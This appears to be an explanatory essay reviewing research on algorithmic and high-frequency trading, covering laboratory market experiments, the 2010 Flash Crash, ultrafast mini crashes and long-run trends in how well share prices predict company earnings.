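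Programs responding to news can look as if they are responding to one another. When a surprising inflation figure comes out, one program changes its quote and others follow within milliseconds. A model used to separate the two kinds of response may attribute one change to the news and the rest to a chain reaction, even though the whole sequence adjusts the price to the news. A response to an earlier trade can also correct the price, as when a market maker restores a quote that a large order has pushed too far.

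Wehrli and Sornette nevertheless treat the triggered part of volatility as inefficient. They calculate that feedback multiplies volatility by 1/(1 − *n*), or about 5 for the E-mini, and note that this is at the lower end of Shiller's range of five to thirteen. The comparison is loose because their formula is for the variance of prices, whereas Shiller compared standard deviations. A fivefold variance means a standard deviation only about 2.2 times as large. Wehrli and Sornette also consider feedback within a single day, while Shiller's puzzle concerns swings that last for years.

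### Laboratory markets with a known value

In a laboratory market, unlike a real one, experimenters can set the fundamental value and check prices against it. Corgnet, DeSantis and Siemroth (2023), in *Algorithmic Trading, Price Efficiency and Welfare*, had people trade an asset that would turn out to have either a high or a low value, and released public news about it partway through trading. In some markets, all the traders were human. In others, a program replaced one trader who had more cash and assets than the rest. One version of the program posted limit orders, like a market maker, and the other sent market orders to accept people's offers.

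Both programs brought prices closer to the true value and reduced volatility, and the limit-order program improved prices more. People in these markets valued the asset differently, so trade could make them better off in total:

| Large trader | Share of possible gains from trade achieved | Effect on human traders' profits |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 35% | (baseline) |
| Limit-order program | 60% | About the same on average |
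| Market-order program | 43% (no clear change from 35%) | Lower |

The limit-order program kept almost all of the extra gains it created. The market-order program profited by accepting people's old offers after the news, before they could withdraw them. This made prices more accurate at the expense of the people trading. The market-order program also earned 49% more than the limit-order program, so a profit-seeking firm would have reason to choose it even though it did less good.

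Asparouhova, Bossaerts and colleagues (2024), in *Humans in charge of trading robots*, let students in Melbourne control the trading programs. The students traded an asset whose value was the sum of its remaining expected dividends. They were told this value in advance, but people in such markets often bid prices far above it. In thirteen sessions the students could launch simple robots as well as trade by hand, and in four they could only trade by hand. Some of the robot sessions let students stop a robot whenever they liked, some did not, and some also fined students who took too long to launch one. The researchers expected that choosing a robot's trading rule in advance would make people think harder about value, and that bubbles would shrink.

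Robots took part in between two-thirds and four-fifths of trades, but bubbles were as large and as frequent as in the manual sessions. In early rounds, the robot sessions had wider spreads and more sudden crashes and surges. Students who used robots earned no more on average, except for those who also kept trading by hand. The comparison shows no sign that robots improved prices, but it included only four manual sessions, all from 2017, and could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

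The two experiments probably differ because their programs had different purposes. Corgnet and colleagues wrote theirs to act on news about value. Asparouhova and colleagues' students could just as easily use a robot to bet that someone else would soon pay more, in which case their speculation would affect the price. This fits the view of trading programs as tools, but it means that a tool can serve its owner without making prices more accurate.

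Results from older experiments are also mixed. Corgnet and colleagues cite several in which programs that exploit price gaps made prices more accurate, while Asparouhova and colleagues cite one from 2006 in which such a program, running without the participants' knowledge, made mispricing worse. The ecology reading is harder to test with such experiments because it concerns programs that react to other programs. Corgnet and colleagues' markets had only one program each. Asparouhova and colleagues' markets could include many robots, and sudden crashes became more common in them, at least until the students gained some experience.

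## What happens to prices faster than a person can react?

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered most of the loss almost as quickly. Researchers have since found thousands of smaller ultrafast events, in which a price moves sharply, and often reverses, in about a second or less. Nobody can intervene in such an event while it is happening, but people may still have helped start it, and much of the disagreement is about whether they did.

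### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Investors were already nervous that day about Greece's debt. By 2:30 p.m. in New York, the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%, and waiting offers to buy the E-mini, the share-index future discussed earlier, had fallen from nearly $6 billion in the morning to $2.65 billion. The main account of what followed is a joint report by staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarises it at length.

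At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect its share holdings against a further fall. The regulators didn't name the company, but according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, which said it hadn't intended to disrupt the market. The company had made a sale at least this large once in the previous year. It combined manual orders with several programs that took price and time into account, and the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell. On 6 May it used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price, and the sale took about twenty minutes.

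This rule is flawed because volume can rise without any new buyers. If HFTs pass the same 1,000 contracts among themselves ten times, they add 10,000 contracts to the volume, and the fund's program sells another 900. Something like this seems to have happened. HFTs were probably among the first buyers of the fund's contracts, and they built up a combined holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44 they sold about 2,000 contracts to reduce that holding, but traded nearly 140,000 in total, a third of all volume. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose, and the price fell by about 3% in those four minutes.

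In the worst fifteen seconds, from 2:45:13 to 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about half the volume, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200 contracts. The regulators' staff compared this to a game of hot potato. Offers to buy shrank to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) explains that the safeguard applies when a cascade of stop orders would move the E-mini more than six index points. Stop orders are orders to sell (or buy) once the price reaches a set level. During the pause, traders could enter and cancel orders, but the exchange matched none of them until it had set a new price by auction. Trading resumed at 2:45:33,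 the price steadied, and by 3:08 it had nearly returned to its level before the drop. The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, and it sold the rest while the price was rising.

Meanwhile, trading in individual shares was also breaking down. Many market makers design their programs to stop when prices move too far, so that people can assess the situation before trading continues. On 6 May those people had to work out whether their data were wrong, whether the exchanges would later cancel trades, and whether there had been a catastrophe they hadn't yet heard about. Some market makers switched to trading by hand but could keep up with only a few shares. Many others withdrew. In some shares the only quotes left were stub quotes, placeholders at absurd prices that let a market maker meet a formal duty to quote. According to CME Group, which runs the Chicago exchange, shares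 in the consultancy Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54, more than two minutes after trading in the E-mini had resumed.

Most shares were back at sensible prices by about 3:00. Over 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, but more than 20,000 trades were at least 60% away from it, and the exchanges cancelled them. Human intervention eventually helped, since buyers returned once firms had checked their data, but it took minutes, and the most extreme prices occurred while people were still deciding what to do.

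### The dispute over causes

The regulators' staff concluded that the fund's program set off the fall and that its interaction with other programs drained the market of buyers. *Crash Cart*, by CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010), summed up the report as finding "no one culprit". *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (Golub, Keane and Poon, 2012) reports that the market-data firm Nanex instead blamed a flood of quotes that delayed the data feeds. Nanex also found that the fund's program only posted offers and never took other traders' bids, and that it sold most of its contracts after the price had reached its low.

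The claim about timing fits the regulators' figures, which show that the fund sold about 40,000 of its 75,000 contracts after the low. The claim about posted offers looks wrong, or at least too strong. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the fund's trades, found that half of its orders were market orders. The regulators' staff looked at the delays in the data feeds and didn't think they were the primary cause.

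The program's sales as prices fell were also large, at 35,000 contracts. Between 2:32 and 2:45, investors who were building up short positions that day sold over 80,000 contracts net, while those building up long positions bought only about 50,000. The fund's sales were larger than that gap. Prices might have fallen anyway, because the market was thin before the fund started selling, but the program probably contributed to the fall.

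Kirilenko and colleagues studied the HFTs' role using records that identified the account behind every E-mini trade. They classified sixteen accounts as HFTs, the most active of those that traded all day without building up large positions. Together these accounts never held more than about 4,000 contracts, either on 6 May or on the three days before, so they would not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. The relationship between their trading and price changes didn't shift significantly as the price fell. Smaller, slower market makers did trade differently during the crash, and some didn't trade at all that day.

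Golub and colleagues say an earlier draft of this study concluded that HFTs didn't trigger the crash but made it worse. The published version goes no further than finding that the HFTs' behaviour didn't change. Both can be true, because selling 2,000 contracts to get back to a comfortable position is routine when plenty of others want to buy, but on 6 May the HFTs did it when hardly anyone wanted to buy.

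### Thousands of crashes in under a second

The E-mini fell for over four minutes before the pause, which gave people at least some time to notice. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, looked for much faster moves in US share prices between 2006 and 2011. They counted a crash when:

- the traded price ticked down at least ten times before ticking up
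- it fell by more than 0.8% in total
- the whole fall took less than 1.5 seconds.

A spike was the same pattern, but with the price rising instead of falling. The researchers found 18,520 crashes and spikes, about fourteen per trading day across the whole market. On 4 November 2009, for example, shares in the bond insurer Ambac fell 14% in 25 milliseconds. Crashes and spikes were about equally common, and the ten stocks with the most events all belonged to financial institutions.

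Johnson and colleagues then asked whether the fastest events differed from the slower ones. Large price moves over longer periods roughly follow a power law, which means that each doubling in size makes a move rarer by a constant factor. A power law fitted events lasting over a second very well, but the fit broke down as they added shorter events, at around 650 milliseconds for crashes and just under a second for spikes. They note that a chess grandmaster needs about 650 milliseconds to realise that her king is in checkmate, and that in many activities people need about a second to notice a cue and act on it. They concluded that below these times the market enters an "all-machine phase", in which only programs set prices. The published version, *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), keeps that phrase.

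### How the model produces crashes

To explain the change, Johnson and colleagues use a model of *N* traders who all watch the same record of the last *m* price moves, each marked as up or down. A strategy is a rule that gives an action for every possible record. Each trader holds at least two strategies, uses whichever has done best lately, and stays out if none has done well enough. There are 2<sup>*m*+1</sup> different strategies in the model, and what matters is how many there are per trader:

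$$\eta = \frac{2^{m+1}}{N}$$

When η is below one, traders outnumber strategies, so many of them end up using the same one and trade in the same direction at the same moment. When it is above one, they rarely coincide. The typical size of price fluctuations, σ, is roughly

$$\sigma \approx \frac{N}{\sqrt{3}\; 2^{(m+1)/2}}\sqrt{1-2^{-2(m+1)}} \quad \text{if } \eta<1$$

$$\sigma \approx \sqrt{N\left(1-\frac{N}{2^{m+1}}\right)} \quad \text{if } \eta>1$$

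The first formula, for traders with two strategies each, is a lower bound. The upper bound is √2 times larger.

Take 100 traders. If they look back at only two price moves, there are 8 strategies, η is 0.08, and σ comes to between 20 and 29. If they look back at nine moves, there are 1,024 strategies, η is 10.24, and σ is 9.5. For comparison, if each trader tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell, the typical gap between the number of buyers and sellers would be 10. With long memories, then, the traders move the price about as much as a crowd acting at random, and with short memories they move it at least twice as much. The difference widens as traders join:

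| | Strategies | σ with 100 traders | σ with 200 traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short memory (*m* = 2) | 8 | 20–29 | 41–57 |
| Long memory (*m* = 9) | 1,024 | 9.5 | 12.7 |

The model can also produce a crash without any news. Suppose *m* is 3 and most traders currently favour strategies that involve selling after three falls in a row. If three falls happen by chance, the crowd sells and causes a fourth. The last three moves are still all falls, so the crowd sells again. This continues until the favoured strategies lose their lead. The price can then rebound in the same way if traders favour buying after three rises.

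### Does this show that people had dropped out?

These equations don't distinguish people from programs, or milliseconds from minutes. Johnson and colleagues draw those distinctions separately, arguing that a program has to be simple to run very fast, so it can't use a long memory, and that people bring variety because they act in many ways and can override their programs. That is plausible, but a crowd of people who all sold after three falls would satisfy the same formula. The model shows that crowding could produce abrupt crashes, but not whether it produced these.

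The statistical evidence has problems too. Johnson and colleagues looked only at events shorter than 1.5 seconds, so their "slow" events all lasted between 1 and 1.5 seconds. These were relatively rare, since events of 100–200 milliseconds were about ten times as common as events of 900–1,000. Slight departures from a power law are easier to detect in a large sample, so the fit might have worsened as the sample grew even if the fastest events were no different in kind. However, they do report that other statistical measures showed the same transition. The match with human reaction times is also less striking than it looks, because those times vary so much with the task that a change at 400 milliseconds or two seconds could probably have been matched to one as well.

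The more basic difficulty is that their data don't show who traded. They acknowledge this and say that choosing between explanations may require the identity of trades and exact details from the exchanges.

Golub and colleagues proposed such an explanation after studying 5,140 events from four volatile months, September to November 2008 and May 2010. They traced most of the events to how US rules treat orders when several exchanges trade the same share. The rules protect only the best price on each exchange. Suppose exchanges A and B each have a bid for 100 shares at $20.00. B also has a bid for 5,000 shares at $19.99, but A's next bids are small and at $19.90, $19.80 and so on. A trader who wants to sell 2,000 shares at once can use intermarket sweep orders to send 100 to B, which satisfies the rule, and the other 1,900 to A. The price on A then falls through one bid after another, even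 though B's bid at $19.99 could have filled the rest of the order. The exchanges' trade records mark trades made this way.

Sweep orders started 68% of the events. In another 5%, an exchange itself sent part of an ordinary order to other exchanges to comply with the rule, then filled the rest at much worse prices. Golub and colleagues couldn't classify the remaining 28%. Sweep orders are common anyway. They made up 32% of volume on the day of the Flash Crash, according to a study the paper cites, but 87% of the trades in these events, a difference large enough to take seriously.

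Johnson and colleagues argued that a faulty regulation aimed at crashes couldn't explain their data, because spikes were as common as crashes. The spikes don't count against Golub and colleagues' explanation, because a large purchase can sweep through the offers on one exchange just as a large sale can sweep through the bids.

This explanation still involves machines. Golub and colleagues suspect that HFTs sent most of the sweep orders, since ordinary investors can't use them. But brokers can, and a broker's program could send one on behalf of a pension fund.

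Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2017), in *Impact and Recovery Process of Mini Flash Crashes*, tested the idea of an all-machine phase more directly. An event should consist of many small steps if programs were setting one another off, but mostly of a single jump in the best quote if one large market order caused it. They found 5,529 events in large US companies' shares in 2007 and 2008. In nearly 60% of them, a single order moved the quote by at least 0.5%, and in over 40%, one order was enough to meet the 0.8% threshold. A person could have sent an order like that, so they concluded that their results don't corroborate Johnson and colleagues' account.

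Braun and colleagues can only say "could have" because they couldn't see who sent the orders either. Their data also recorded times only to the second, so they had to assume that trades within a second were evenly spaced. About 40% of the events had no single dominant order, and chain reactions could explain many of those. But they do show that an event too fast for anyone to react to can still have a simple cause.

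Their data also suggest a more ordinary reason why bank shares had so many events. Goldman Sachs had 124 in 2008 and Apple only nine. Goldman's order book had many empty price levels between the waiting orders, while Apple's was densely filled, so the same market order would have moved Goldman's price much further. Johnson and colleagues had wondered whether the events in bank shares were early signs of the 2008 financial crisis, like the tiny cracks that appear before a machine part breaks. It seems at least as likely that the crisis caused the events by making bank shares harder to trade.

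### Thin order books and recovery

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended this work with more recent data on 100 heavily traded US shares. They found 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. American Airlines shares had 444 on 28 January 2021 alone, during a short squeeze, in which rising prices force people who have bet against a share to buy it back. Even without that day, 2021 had almost twice as many events as 2014.

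The spread tended to widen before an event began, and the biggest jumps came with relatively little trading. Events clustered just after the market opened at 9:30 and just after it closed at 4:00, when there are fewer waiting orders. Henrichs and colleagues think traders usually cancel limit orders first, which leaves gaps in the book, and then a market order hits one. Joulin and colleagues guessed something similar about slower jumps without news. Since any trader can cancel an order or send a market order, Henrichs and colleagues conclude that the mix of people and programs doesn't matter. They add that the pattern was similar in 2007–08, 2014 and 2021, although HFTs' share of trading changed over that time.

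The evidence for thin order books is good, but the conclusion that it doesn't matter who trades is weaker, because programs already did much of the trading in all of those years and the data again have no trader labels. Speed may also affect how the gaps arise. In 38% of Golub and colleagues' events, the best quotes on the public feed disappeared without trading, apparently because their owners cancelled them faster than the feed could report. Programs almost certainly did this. They may contribute to ultrafast events mainly by withdrawing offers, which studies of large orders can't detect.

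By the standard suggested earlier, a price that is wrong for half a second is a minor failure. About a quarter of the events in Braun and colleagues' data had almost fully reversed after a single trade, which suggests an accident rather than news. In about 30%, the price was still near its extreme many trades later, though some of those moves may have been justified. Henrichs and colleagues found that the first 50 to 100 trades usually determine whether a price will recover. Even when it does, there is some cost to traders. Golub and colleagues found that the spread across all exchanges averaged 0.24% in the minute before an event and 0.58% in the minute after.

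### What HFTs do during sudden moves

Data that identify the type of trader exist for some of these years, and the results are mixed. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, found that when a single share moved sharply, high-frequency traders (HFTs) on average traded against the move and absorbed other traders' orders. When several shares moved sharply at once, HFTs took more liquidity than they supplied. The study found little evidence that HFTs caused the moves. An earlier draft, using Nasdaq data from 2008 and 2009, described HFTs as more helpful during price jumps than at ordinary times, according to FindKnowDo's *Academic Paper Asserts Benefits of High-Frequency Trading and Extreme Price Movements*.

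Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached nearly the opposite conclusion using data on 74 Nasdaq shares from 2008–2010. The behaviour of high-frequency traders was ambiguous overall. But on one measure, the balance between their buying and selling, they made extreme price moves lasting 1.5 seconds significantly worse, and other traders helped prices recover.

The length of the window may explain much of the difference. Henrichs and colleagues note that Brogaard and colleagues defined extreme moves by price changes over ten seconds. Kirilenko and colleagues found that HFTs in the E-mini tended to buy in the same second as a price rise and for a few seconds after it, but had begun to sell by about ten seconds. Trading this way adds to a one-second move and may well dampen a ten-second one. This explanation is only a guess, because the E-mini isn't a Nasdaq share, but it would allow both sets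 of results to be right.

The result for several shares at once is probably more important, because an investor can wait out a one-second crash in a single share more easily than a general fall. The result also makes sense because HFTs are willing to hold only small positions. A firm that has bought too much of one falling share can limit its risk by selling something similar, but this doesn't work when everything is falling. On 6 May 2010, HFTs in the share market were net sellers during the broad decline, like most other traders, and some stopped trading once individual shares began to collapse.

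## Do share prices still predict what companies will earn?

For companies deciding what to build and lenders deciding whom to fund, the accuracy of share prices over months and years matters more than their movements within seconds. Companies eventually publish their earnings, so researchers can check whether an old share price predicted the direction of those earnings.

### Scoring prices against later earnings

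Bai and colleagues score prices by comparing companies with one another. For each year from 1960, they take the non-financial companies in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large US companies, and ask whether those with higher valuations went on to earn more. For prices in year *t* and earnings *h* years later, they fit the equation

$$\frac{E_{i,t+h}}{A_{i,t}} = a + b\,\log\!\left(\frac{M_{i,t}}{A_{i,t}}\right) + c\,\frac{E_{i,t}}{A_{i,t}} + \text{sector}_i + \varepsilon_i$$

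where *E* is company *i*'s earnings before interest and taxes, *A* its total assets and *M* the market value of its shares. The *c* term accounts for what anyone could predict from current earnings, and the sector term for differences between industries. The coefficient *b* therefore measures what the share price adds.

A high *b* means little if investors value all companies almost equally. Bai and colleagues therefore multiply it by the spread of valuations across companies (the standard deviation, σ):

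$$\text{price informativeness} = b \times \sigma\!\left(\log\frac{M}{A}\right)$$

For prices in 2009 and earnings five years later, *b* was 0.061. Multiplying this by the spread, which averaged about 0.88 from 1986 to 2014, gives an informativeness of roughly 0.054, or 5.4 cents of yearly earnings per dollar of assets.

If two companies in the same sector each have $10 billion of assets and the same current earnings, but investors value one at $5 billion and the other at $12 billion, the equation predicts that the second will earn about $530 million a year more than the first in five years' time. The gap between those valuations is almost exactly one standard deviation. For earnings one year ahead, *b* was only 0.039, so the predicted difference is $340 million. Prices add less to short-term forecasts because this year's earnings are already a good guide to next year's.

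### Large companies and the rest

These are the average results by decade, in cents of later yearly earnings per dollar of assets:

| Year of price | S&P 500: 1 year ahead | 3 years | 5 years | All companies: 1 year ahead | 3 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 2.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| 1970s | 2.0 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| 1980s | 2.4 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
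| 1990s | 2.4 | 4.5 | 5.6 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.5 |
| 2000s | 2.5 | 4.7 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| From 2010 | 2.3 | 4.0 | – | 0.7 | 1.5 | – |

Bai and colleagues fit a straight line through the yearly figures for the S&P 500. On that line, informativeness was about 60% higher in 2010 than in 1960 for earnings three years ahead and 80% higher for five years ahead, but only mildly higher for one year ahead. The size of the rise depends on how they measure earnings. It is 75% at three years and 150% at five with cash flow from operations, but 25% and 50% with net income, and chance could plausibly explain the net income rise.

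Most of the rise came before 1990. The five-year figure rose by half between the 1970s and the 1980s, and its small increase from the 1980s to the 2000s is within the margin of error. Bai and colleagues attribute the weaker later growth to a dip around 2000, when many highly valued companies went on to earn little, and describe the trend as otherwise steady. The three-year figure from 2010 onwards is lower again, but it is based on only two years of prices.

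Across all companies, the informativeness of share prices seems to have fallen by about three-quarters for earnings one year ahead, and by much less for earnings five years ahead. Bai and colleagues think this is because the mix of listed companies changed. From the late 1970s, many young and unprofitable companies listed on Nasdaq, and their earnings are harder to predict. Average yearly earnings across all companies fell from 9% of assets in 1960–1985 to slightly below zero in 1986–2014, while the average for S&P 500 companies hardly changed.

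This explanation is plausible, since prices became less informative in the same years that the mix of companies changed. The decline was also confined to companies in which institutions such as pension funds and mutual funds owned relatively few shares. If the explanation is right, markets didn't get worse at pricing the same kind of company, but the share price of a typical listed company still became a poorer guide to its earnings.

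### Two drafts that found no improvement

The S&P 500 result reverses what the same economists first reported. In their October 2012 draft, Bai and colleagues found that prices had become no more informative since 1960 and that earnings announcements surprised investors more than they used to. In December 2013, they still found no improvement in either shares or corporate bonds.

The published paper attributes the 2013 draft's conclusion to three differences in method. The draft didn't adjust for inflation, correct for companies that left the stock market, or examine earnings five years ahead. The published version replaces a departed company's missing earnings with those of other companies in its industry.

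Inflation widens the gaps between companies' later earnings. If consumer prices rise by 8% a year for five years, a real gap of 4 cents per dollar of assets looks like almost 6 cents. High inflation therefore made share prices in the 1970s and early 1980s seem to predict earnings better than they did, which hid the later improvement.

All three changes seem justified, and adjusting for inflation is clearly right. But a trend that reasonable people could miss entirely in two drafts is not very robust. Some of the supporting evidence also changed. The 2013 draft found that prices were no more informative for companies with traded options (contracts that let investors bet on a share's rise or fall). In the published version, informativeness rose more for those companies than for others.

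### More data, mainly about large growth companies

Prices may predict earnings better because investors know more, or because earnings have become easier to predict. Farboodi, Matray and colleagues (2022), in *Where Has All the Data Gone?*, try to separate the two. In their model, informativeness is the product of three terms:

$$\text{informativeness} = \underbrace{\frac{V}{\sigma_P}}_{\text{volatility}} \times \underbrace{\frac{g^h}{r-g}}_{\text{growth}} \times \underbrace{\left(1-\frac{U}{V}\right)}_{\text{data}}$$

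*V* is how uncertain a company's cash flow would be if nobody did any research, and *U* is how uncertain it remains for the average investor (both are variances). The data term is therefore the fraction of the uncertainty that investors' information removes. *σ<sub>P</sub>* is the typical size of price movements specific to the company, *g* measures how far its cash flows persist or grow from year to year, and *r* is one plus the interest rate. The researchers can estimate all the other terms directly, so they solve for the data term.

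They did this for US companies from the 1960s to the 2010s, with earnings three years ahead. Large companies are the 500 with the highest market value, and high-growth companies are those with a high market value relative to their accounting value. These are their estimates of the data term, as percentages:

| Decade | Large companies, high growth | Large companies, low growth | Small companies, high growth | Small companies, low growth |
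|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960s | 36% | 4% | 84% | 6% |
| 1970s | 40% | 9% | 8% | 12% |
| 1980s | 57% | 4% | 22% | 12% |
| 1990s | 44% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| 2000s | 95% | 38% | 80% | 36% |
| 2010s | 95% | 3% | 50% | 17% |

Large growth companies show why the separation is useful. Their cash flows became less persistent, so the growth term fell from about 26 to 7. On its own, this would have cut informativeness by roughly three-quarters, but informativeness rose by half. In the model, better-informed investors account for the difference.

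Farboodi and colleagues conclude that data about the other groups stagnated. Their estimates support this for low-growth companies, apart from a temporary rise in the 2000s, but the figures for small growth companies are too erratic to show any trend. The 95% figure is a cap, which they imposed because the formula had produced an impossible value above 100%. The estimates are therefore better evidence that large growth companies pulled ahead of the other groups than of how much investors know about those companies.

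Their explanation is that research on large companies pays better. An investor who discovers something about a company worth $500 billion can put far more money into its shares than into those of a company worth $500 million. As the largest companies grew, studying them became more profitable.

### Does the market have to know about each company separately?

Eduardo Dávila and Cecilia Parlatore relate changes in a share's price to changes in what the company pays or earns, rather than forecasting later earnings from today's price. They use the results to work out how far an outside observer should trust the price. In the 2018 draft of their paper, *Identifying Price Informativeness*, the median US share scored 0.02 on a scale from zero to one. At that score, if the price alone suggested a payoff $10 higher than expected, the observer should raise the estimate by only 20 cents. The published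 version (2025) reports that the median and average scores have both risen steadily since the mid-1980s.

Farboodi and colleagues calculated a related measure from an earlier version of this work and found that it fell for all four of their groups, mainly because they had removed the movements that companies' prices and earnings have in common. When they put those movements back, the measure rose.

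Suppose investors correctly foresee a recession, and the shares of every carmaker fall before their profits do, but investors can't tell which carmaker will suffer most. Prices then predict earnings well on a measure that includes movements common to all carmakers, and badly on a measure that leaves those movements out. Farboodi and colleagues suggest that prices may have become better at reflecting news about the whole market and worse at reflecting news about single companies. That would help a bank supervisor worried about a recession, but not a carmaker's board deciding whether to build another factory.

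### Have markets become less efficient?

Cliff Asness, who co-founded the investment firm AQR, argues in *The Less-Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2024) that over more than thirty years markets have become worse at pricing shares relative to one another, particularly over medium horizons. His main evidence is the value spread, the gap in valuation between the cheapest and the most expensive shares. According to The Irish Times' *Is social media keeping stock prices crazy for longer?* (2024), he cites data showing that such gaps have become wider and last longer. He suspects that index funds and very low interest rates have contributed, but mostly blames technology, game-like trading apps and social media.

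The expensive companies may be about to earn far more, so a wide gap doesn't prove a mistake. Asness seems well aware of this, as he said in an interview excerpted in The Acquirer's Multiple's *Cliff Asness* (2024) that there would be no proof of his claim.

*The Impressive Markets Hypothesis* (Ezratty, Garvey and colleagues, 2026), by four researchers at the asset manager BlackRock, tested whether share prices still predict companies' later results. It used data on over 3,000 US shares a year from 2004 to 2024. According to a summary by Alpha Architect (2026), the researchers predicted each company's operating cash flow one year ahead from its valuation and current profitability. When valuation was one standard deviation higher, predicted cash flow rose from about 10% of assets to nearly 14%. Prices forecast no worse when the valuation gap between expensive and cheap shares was wide.

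They also split cash flow into two parts:

$$\frac{\text{cash flow}}{\text{assets}} = \frac{\text{sales}}{\text{assets}} \times \frac{\text{cash flow}}{\text{sales}}$$

Prices became better at predicting how much a company sells and worse at predicting how much of each dollar of sales it keeps as profit. Ezratty and colleagues link this to the data that investors can now buy, such as card payments and web traffic. Of the twenty most popular data products in 2021, twelve were about revenue and only one was clearly about costs.

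This is good evidence that prices still contain information about companies, but it only partly answers Asness. It covers only one year ahead, while he worries most about medium horizons, and it starts in 2004, well into the period of decline he describes.

Both sides could also be right for a more basic reason. Informativeness, as Bai and colleagues define it, measures how well prices sort companies, but not whether the gaps between them are the right size. Suppose investors become more excitable, so that every gap in log valuation doubles while the ranking stays the same. The spread rises from 0.88 to 1.76, *b* halves from 0.061 to about 0.03, and informativeness is still 5.4 cents. But a company that was worth 2.4 times as much as its rival is now worth almost six times as much, though the future earnings of both are unchanged. BlackRock's test would detect this if it used raw valuations,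 because their coefficient should then shrink when spreads are wide, but not if it rescaled valuations each year.

Later returns offer another check. If investors increasingly overpay for expensive shares, those shares should do increasingly badly afterwards. Bai and colleagues confirmed that expensive shares tend to have lower later returns. Their estimates are noisy, but show no trend in this pattern between 1960 and 2014. Economists have commonly held that differences in later returns explain little of the difference between companies' valuations, but *The Return of Return Dominance* argues that individual shares are more like the market as a whole, where most of the variation in valuations is related to later returns.

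A measure based on trading profits suggests that the market is efficient. In *The Value of Information*, Kadan and Manela (2026) estimate how much better-informed traders can gain at other traders' expense. They multiply the market's net buying by the price change that accompanies it, moment by moment, assuming that informed traders spread their orders too smoothly to affect the result. For US shares from 2003 to 2024, the estimated gains were only 0.04% of the market's value a year, while investors paid active managers about 0.50% a year in fees. One interpretation they offer is that the market is highly efficient, which would leave informed traders little to gain. But this method probably misses much of what worries Asness, since a share that stays overpriced for three years produces little of this profit if nobody trades on the error.

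Both investment firms have a commercial interest in their conclusions. Asness argues that investors who bet against the mispricing should earn more in the long run, and AQR sells strategies that buy cheap shares. Ezratty and colleagues see a major opportunity for active managers to research companies' costs, and BlackRock runs active funds. Their tests are still a better guide than their motives, and so far the tests support a limited conclusion. Prices still help to forecast companies' results, and expensive shares may be more overpriced than they used to be, though this has not been established.

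### What the trends can say about machines

The timing gives little support to the idea that trading programs made prices more informative. Most of the rise in informativeness for S&P 500 companies came before 1990, and by the account given earlier, high-frequency traders still sent less than a tenth of US share orders in 2000–2002. Bai and colleagues found no break in the trend around 2001, when US exchanges switched to quoting prices in cents, though their five-year figures end with prices from 2009. By contrast, Farboodi and colleagues estimate that investors' private information more than quadrupled in all four groups between the 1990s and the 2000s, and they link this to the spread of information technology in finance. Their estimates then fell in every group in the 2010s, although computer use did not decline.

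Too much else changed over these decades. Institutions owned about 20% of the average company's shares in 1980 and 60% in 2014. Among S&P 500 companies, shares changed hands about five times as often after 1985 as before, and options on most of the companies began trading. Companies may also have disclosed more. Bai and colleagues argue that disclosure can't be the whole explanation, because managers already know what they disclose, so disclosing more wouldn't improve their own decisions. Yet they found that since the early 1970s, companies' investment spending had become about 50% better at predicting earnings five years later, though the result is only marginally significant.

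Even an increase in what investors contribute to prices could come from either new facts or better analysis of public data. *The opposing informational effects of AI trading* (Shimao, 2026) compares an investor who visits a supplier and discovers unexpectedly strong orders with one whose program finds a subtle pattern in published reports. Both may trade profitably and move the price, but only the first adds a fact that wasn't already public. In Shimao's model, as better programs spread, the information prices add to the best analysis of public data falls by about 13%, while the information they add for someone who can do only simpler analysis rises by about 36%.

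The yearly regression is like the person who can do only simpler analysis, because it uses only a company's sector and current earnings. It could therefore show prices becoming more informative while they revealed fewer new facts. Shimao found a similar difference in forecasts of US companies' quarterly earnings. Adding the share price, market value and latest monthly return reduced the squared errors of a simple forecasting model by 0.60%, but those of a richer model by only 0.14%. How much a price measurably improves a forecast therefore depends on the information the forecaster already has, though this doesn't show that programs caused any of the long-run trends.

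A flat trend is just as hard to interpret. Cheaper data could have improved prices while automated trading discouraged some investors from doing research, and the two effects could have cancelled out. To separate them, researchers need to compare shares that are otherwise similar but that programs trade to different degrees.

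## Does automated trading discourage research into long-run value?

Economists have made several such comparisons since about 2018, mostly to test whether fast trading programs discourage research. Investors pay for research because they expect to trade profitably on what they find. If fast programs take part of that profit, investors may do less research, and prices will then contain less information, however quickly they adjust.

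### Why prices can't reveal everything

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz set out the underlying argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). Share prices have to stay wrong by enough to reward the people who correct them. If prices already reflected everything that anyone could find out, an investor would learn nothing new from research, so nobody would pay for it. But without research, prices couldn't reflect what it would have found.

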